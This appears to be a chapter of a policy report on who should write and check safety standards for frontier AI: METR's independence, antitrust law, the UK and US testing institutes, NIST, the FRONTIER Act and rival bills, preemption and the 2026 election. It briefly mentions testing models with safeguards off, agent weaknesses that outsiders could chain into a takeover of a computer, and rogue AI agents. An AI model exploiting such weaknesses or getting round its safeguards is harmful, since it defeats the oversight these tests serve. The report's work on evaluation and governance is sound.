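Sacks's criticism extends to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The argument over METR matters for the Standards Authority because only a few organisations can do this work, and any body that certified evaluators would have to decide which were independent.

METR could be biased in two ways. It might be too friendly to developers and make its tests too easy, because it needs their permission to test unreleased models and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Or it might be too inclined to find danger and make its tests too strict, because it exists to study dangerous capabilities and many of its staff and donors are worried about them. These biases would have opposite effects, so critics who allege both need to say which they think is larger.

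METR says that it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has received free access to models and computing credits. It has also published a result that was awkward both for companies that sell AI tools and for people who expect AI to become dangerous quickly. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. Publishing such a result suggests that an evaluator is impartial, though one study can't prove that METR always is.

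METR still depends on developers for access, which is a problem because a developer that disliked its report on one model could refuse to let it test the next. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept would face the same problem, because a company that invites evaluators can usually ask them to leave. A standard could address this by fixing the period of access in advance and requiring any company that ends it early to explain why publicly.

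Using more than one evaluator would also help, as would letting someone other than the developer choose at least one of them. If a sceptic of AI risk nominated one team and a safety campaigner nominated another, and both found that a model could break into a simulated power company, the dispute about METR's motives would matter much less.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement on how to test models is fairly easy to defend, because companies in many industries set technical standards together, but an agreement to slow down is much harder to defend. If three developers agreed to postpone their next models by six months, customers would have to wait for better products while the developers saved money on computing, as might happen with an ordinary cartel.

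American courts have been unsympathetic to competitors who say they restrained trade for safety. An engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed on a slowdown might have better evidence of danger than the engineers had, but a court might not let them use it.

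This explains why Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. It is also a problem for Hassabis, who told the Los Angeles Times that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. A federal agency with the right powers could order a pause without the companies' agreement. If the Standards Authority coordinated one without the government, its members would risk lawsuits from customers and rivals, who can claim three times their losses.

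Since 2004, a standards body that notifies the government of its work has usually had to pay only actual damages if that work turns out to break antitrust law. This limit doesn't cover the companies that take part, though, and the Standards Authority's founders are the ones who would be worth suing.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust bill on AI safety cooperation. The case for an antitrust exemption is strongest for sharing information about dangers, since customers lose nothing when one developer warns another that its safeguards don't work. It is weaker for agreements about which models to release and when. Legislators could exempt information sharing automatically and require a government official to approve each release agreement, with each approval lasting a limited time. They could also exclude any discussion of prices or customers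 from the exemption.

An exemption would give Congress bargaining power, because developers want legal protection for their cooperation. The public, in turn, has an interest in seeing what they agree to. Congress could grant the protection only to a body that published its draft standards, gave competitors and outside experts a vote, and let a federal agency change its rules. The agency would need staff who understood the rules well enough to change them. Congress could also require the founders to pay several years of funding in advance, so that a company unhappy with a test result could not cut the budget by leaving.

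## Government bodies as standard-setters in the United States and Britain

A federal agency with power over an industry body's rules would need staff who could judge those rules. Britain and the United States have each set up a government body to test frontier models, which gives officials a source of technical knowledge besides the developers. Neither body can block a model's release, and both still depend on developers for much of what they need.

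### Money, staff and pay

The British government announced a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year and employs more than 100 technical staff.

The institute's researchers can earn up to about £145,000, which is a lot for a British civil servant but much less than a frontier developer pays an experienced researcher. Paying 100 people the maximum would cost £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of the institute's budget. The budget must also cover computing and outside research, but civil service pay rules are probably a bigger obstacle to matching the developers' salaries than a lack of money.

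The American body started with much less. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, and Congress provided $10 million for 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A year later, Congress had still not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a future secretary could reorganise or close it fairly easily. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, though agencies can pay some specialists more.

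The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years. That is ten times the 2024 figure, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. CAISI would develop voluntary guidelines and standards, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) would instead create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the committee approved its parts of the wider package in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

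### What testers need from developers

A tester who can use only the public version of a model mostly learns how well its safeguards work. Suppose that version refuses 48 of the 50 exercises in a cyberattack test and completes the other two. With its safeguards switched off, the same model might complete 20. The second result shows what the model could do if someone got round the safeguards or stole the weights. Unless the developer has published the weights, testers can get the version without safeguards only from the developer.

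Testers also benefit from knowing how the safeguards work. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI models with some protections switched off, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and the internal reasoning of the programs that monitored for misuse. Without this help, an outsider might spend weeks discovering something an OpenAI engineer could explain in an hour.

Computing power can be a problem too. Ten attempts at each of 50 long exercises would require 500 runs. If each run cost $1,000, testing one model would cost $500,000, or 5% of the American institute's 2024 budget. A developer could waive the charge, but testers would then need its permission to repeat a doubtful result. Britain has given UK AISI priority access to public supercomputers, which helps with models whose weights are available but not with those that developers will run only on their own servers.

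### What public testers can find

Both institutes have found problems that developers' own staff had missed. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An outsider could have combined them with another attack to take control of the computer the agent was using. UK AISI had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI fixed many of these problems, so the public benefited from tests that no law required.

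In 2026 UK AISI published evaluations of how well new models could attack simulated computer networks, and found that the models were improving quickly. A standard covering models' ability to carry out cyberattacks would need similar tests, and a government body can evidently build and run them. This weakens the claim that only developers know how to test their models, although developers still had to provide access to them.

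A simulated network often lacks the security staff and alarms of a well-defended company, so a model that succeeds in a simulation might fail against a real target. Ministers would still have to decide what test score should prevent a release.

Governments know more than developers do about some subjects that AI safety tests cover, so a developer writing those tests alone would lack relevant knowledge. Intelligence agencies study how foreign states break into power grids, and government weapons laboratories hold secrets about nuclear weapons that no AI company may see. American nuclear officials have helped Anthropic develop a program to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

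### Risks for public testers

Developers can refuse to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given the British institute access to models before release, although the government had said the previous November that they had promised to. Access later improved, but British law still doesn't require it. American reviews are voluntary too, as the title of Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) indicates.

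Like METR, a government tester with only voluntary access has to worry that a developer will refuse it the next model, but a government can solve this problem by legislating. A statute could give UK AISI 30 days to test every frontier model, along with a version without safeguards. Testers would then have less reason to fear that an unwelcome result would cause them to lose access.

The movement of staff between government and developers is harder to deal with. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had also worked at OpenAI. They could hardly have learned as much about frontier models anywhere else. But officials who share a background with developers may share their assumptions, as Kwak argued about financial regulators. Officials who hope to join a developer may also not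 want to offend it.

A ban on joining a developer for two years after leaving government would reduce the second problem, but it would also put off recruits, especially at civil service pay. A narrower rule could stop officials from evaluating a company they had recently left or were negotiating with. Public bodies could also hire more people who learned to break into computer systems while working at security companies rather than at AI developers.

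Finally, a government body might rely on developers' tests. Reusing a good test saves months, but it repeats the developer's mistakes about what to look for. If every developer tested whether a model could attack a company network but not whether it could sabotage a water system, officials who used those tests would miss the risk to water systems too. UK AISI has reduced this dependence by building its own tests and publishing Inspect, a free tool for running them. Other researchers can use Inspect to check UK AISI's methods, at least on models they can access.

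### How NIST drafts standards

NIST lets companies contribute to its guidance while its own staff write the text. For its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, it asked the public for information, held workshops and released drafts for comment. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. In 2024 NIST also set up a consortium on AI safety with more than 200 members, including the leading developers, universities and civil society groups.

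NIST's guidance is voluntary, but legislators can give it legal effect. In Texas, following NIST's framework can help a company defend itself under the state's AI law. A 1995 federal law requires agencies to use private bodies' standards where practical instead of writing their own. NIST has therefore experimented with "zero drafts", early texts on AI that it prepares with public comments and then offers to private standards committees. Writing the first draft lets NIST influence a committee's agenda, but the committee decides what to keep.

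NIST's work on encryption shows how outsiders can supply expertise without taking control. In 1997 it invited anyone to propose a new encryption standard. Cryptographers then spent years publicly trying to break 15 competing designs, and in 2000 NIST chose one by two Belgians. The competitors were experts with good reasons to expose each other's mistakes. NIST needed enough expertise to judge the designs but didn't have to create the winning one itself.

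NIST did worse with a method for generating random numbers that it adopted in 2006. The National Security Agency (NSA), which employed many more cryptographers than NIST, had promoted the method. In 2007 outside researchers warned that whoever had chosen certain numbers in it might be able to predict its output and so read other people's secrets. NIST moved to withdraw the method only in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness deliberately. Outside advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

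NIST could try a contest for AI tests like the one it ran for encryption. Each developer might submit a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the others would try to show how a dangerous model could pass it. This would work less well than it did for encryption, because rivals couldn't inspect the unreleased models on which each developer had tried its test. CAISI might have to inspect those models itself.

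### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 to create a national framework for the most advanced AI models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill divides the drafting of standards among developers, a new official and private verifiers.

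Under the bill described in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each large developer would write its own safety framework, as under California's SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and review them every year. A minimum, such as ten attempts at each exercise in a cyberattack test, could limit how lax a framework can be, which SB 53 does not do.

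It is uncertain whether the minimum would be this specific. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a framework must include information on how the developer identifies its risk thresholds, assesses its models and uses outside assessors, among other topics. The Under Secretary's rules must address each of these topics, but they could do so by requiring every framework to state the number of attempts, without setting that number.

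The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, as under California's SB 813. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate, and could take advice from expert panels.

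A verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's anticipated benefits. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the true chance is 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and the model should fail. Nobody can yet reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the verdict would depend heavily on who made the estimate.

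Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the bill leaves this cost-benefit analysis, and the initial decision to release a dangerous model, to companies with a strong incentive to release it. The verifier would partly address this objection. It would have much better access to the developer's records than an auditor under the Illinois law, and it would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the developer would choose the verifier, which would bring the problems that the same arrangement caused in credit ratings.

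The bill gives verifiers one good reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. A verifier might protect itself by listing every conceivable defect, which would make its reports less useful, but a long list of warnings would still give officials more information than a short certificate.

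The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model in an emergency. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only if the Secretary again found an imminent risk. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. The bill would also forbid any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on these grounds. Developers could then plan around one procedure, but if the Secretary were unwilling to act, no other federal official could.

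Much would therefore depend on a new office that the bill describes only briefly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions section creates the Under Secretary's post. The Secretary would appoint this official, who would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the minimum requirements, the licensing rules for verifiers and the criteria for when a modified model needs a new assessment. NIST took 18 months to write its voluntary framework. The office would still have to recruit staff, so it would be tempted to copy the developers' existing frameworks and might have no realistic alternative.

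The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies the bill covers, but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the Under Secretary couldn't extend the law to cover it. This would be a reasonable way to protect small companies if dangerous models always took more computing power to build over time, but more efficient training often means they take less.

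Some safety groups still considered the bill a clear improvement on the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that supports mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its auditing provisions and narrower effect on state law.

### Trahan's revision and the rival plans

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The revised bill would let the government assign evaluators to developers, which would bring the scheme closer to the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. It would also let officials issue corrective orders, which could require a specific repair without a prior finding that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would establish a new office in the Commerce Department.

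According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico had reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. These requirements would cover an area that the European code had left partly to companies' judgment, since the EU's chairs had taken automated AI research off their list of systemic risks.

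Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs objected that companies currently write their own rules. Whether the bill changes this will depend on who decides what a framework must contain. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

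According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal, in which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models. His proposal gives a clearer role than the other one does to a government body that already has technical staff.

Anthropic has also written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer. But the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company that gives legislators a complete draft can set the agenda before any public drafting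 starts. Legislators can also use the draft critically, since it shows where a well-informed developer would put the limits.

Dario Amodei went further on 30 November in an outline of possible legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed compulsory safety thresholds, government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. This was a large shift for Anthropic, which in 2024 opposed letting California prescribe the content of safety plans. But a compulsory wait would also stop rivals from overtaking a company that was already being careful.

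| Proposal | Who decides the details? | Who could stop a model? | What happens to state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers, within minimum requirements set by an Under Secretary; verifiers propose their own methods | The Secretary of Commerce, temporarily | States could not add rules on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting |
| Trahan's revision, November | Full text still to come; government could assign evaluators | Government could also order corrections | Stronger state laws would survive |
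| SAFE AI Act outline | Full text still to come | Government, in an emergency | Stronger state laws would survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers publish safety plans, and registered evaluators review them | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Federal law would override some state laws |
| Jayapal's charter plan | A new federal authority would manage testing | Government, by refusing approval or ordering a shutdown | States could adopt stricter rules |

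The last plan, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, would move the most power to the government. High-risk systems would have to prove their safety in isolated government facilities before release, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charter fees would fund the new authority. The plan would reduce developers' control over testing but require far more expertise in government than either institute has now. Congress would also have to judge individual companies, which would give each one a strong reason to lobby and donate.

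### One national rule or many

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single, "minimally burdensome" national policy. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he regards AI as critical to global competition and the stock market. Supporters of the June draft made a similar argument. Representative Erin Houchin said that fifty different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers.

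There is a good case for national rules. If each state required its own test at a cost of $1 million, a developer would pay $50 million, and the other 49 tests might reveal little that the first had missed. Small developers would suffer most. Fifty states also can't each recruit 100 people who understand frontier models. But by the autumn of 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier safety laws, and those laws were fairly similar, so the high cost of complying with different state rules was still mostly a prediction.

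Preemption can set either a ceiling or a floor. Suppose federal rules require five attempts at each exercise in a cyberattack test and California wants ten. If the federal rule is a ceiling, developers need to allow only five. If it is a floor, those doing business in California must allow ten. A ceiling makes the quality of the federal rule much more important, because states cannot strengthen a weak one.

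The June draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The Business Software Alliance supported the draft, while critics of its preemption included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace all three states' frontier laws. The July bill covered fewer subjects, but its preemption would never expire, as ARI complained.

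A three-year limit would have forced companies to return to Congress and defend the federal rule. Permanent preemption removes that pressure and much of developers' reason to support later improvements. It also leaves an industry with only one set of rules to influence. Laffont and Martimort's argument for dividing oversight among several regulators applies here, but so does Moss and Carpenter's worry about spreading scarce experts too thinly. A federal floor would address both concerns fairly well, because CAISI could supply expertise nationally and states could still add to a weak standard.

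On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals asked the Senate for such a floor. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), said that any law should "empower the government, not AI companies", to set binding safety standards, and it also called for compulsory, independent evaluations. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so their agreement is unlikely to reflect a single commercial interest.

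The letter is more persuasive about who should set the rules than about how officials would know what to require. Its signatories cited rogue AI agents and companies' incomplete disclosures, which are good reasons not to rely on voluntary promises. But a binding test written by people who don't understand it could still let dangerous models through. A law that followed the letter would need to give an agency the power to write rules, fund government testers, and give those testers access to models.

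### Campaign money on both sides

People in the AI industry have spent heavily on elections, but for different causes. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and later signed the coalition letter. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

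These sums fit Stigler's account of regulation, but he usually wrote about industries that wanted one thing. When AI money supports both sides, a politician who offends one donor may find another, and voters hear more of the arguments. The public gets less protection where the donors agree. For example, if both groups accepted a law that let developers write most of their own frameworks, neither would have much reason to pay for a campaign against it.

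### After the November election

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report. They take over in January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Legislators can't infer from this which safety standard voters want, since many of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models.

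Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans if they all voted together. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably achievable but that a veto would be hard to override without greatly weakening the rules. He suggests starting with popular measures, such as whistleblower protections, or attaching provisions to bills Congress must pass.

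Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. By 4 December, according to AP, legislators hadn't agreed on the main elements of a law or on preemption. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will be a member of the new Congress. He now wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

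Even a strong law would start under an administration that prefers what Trump has called self-policing. Under the July bill, his Commerce Secretary would choose the official who sets the minimum requirements. That official could meet every deadline and still require developers to do little more than describe what they already do. Congress could reduce this risk by putting a few demanding requirements in the statute, such as access to models without safeguards, and leaving the official to decide the details that will soon be out of date.
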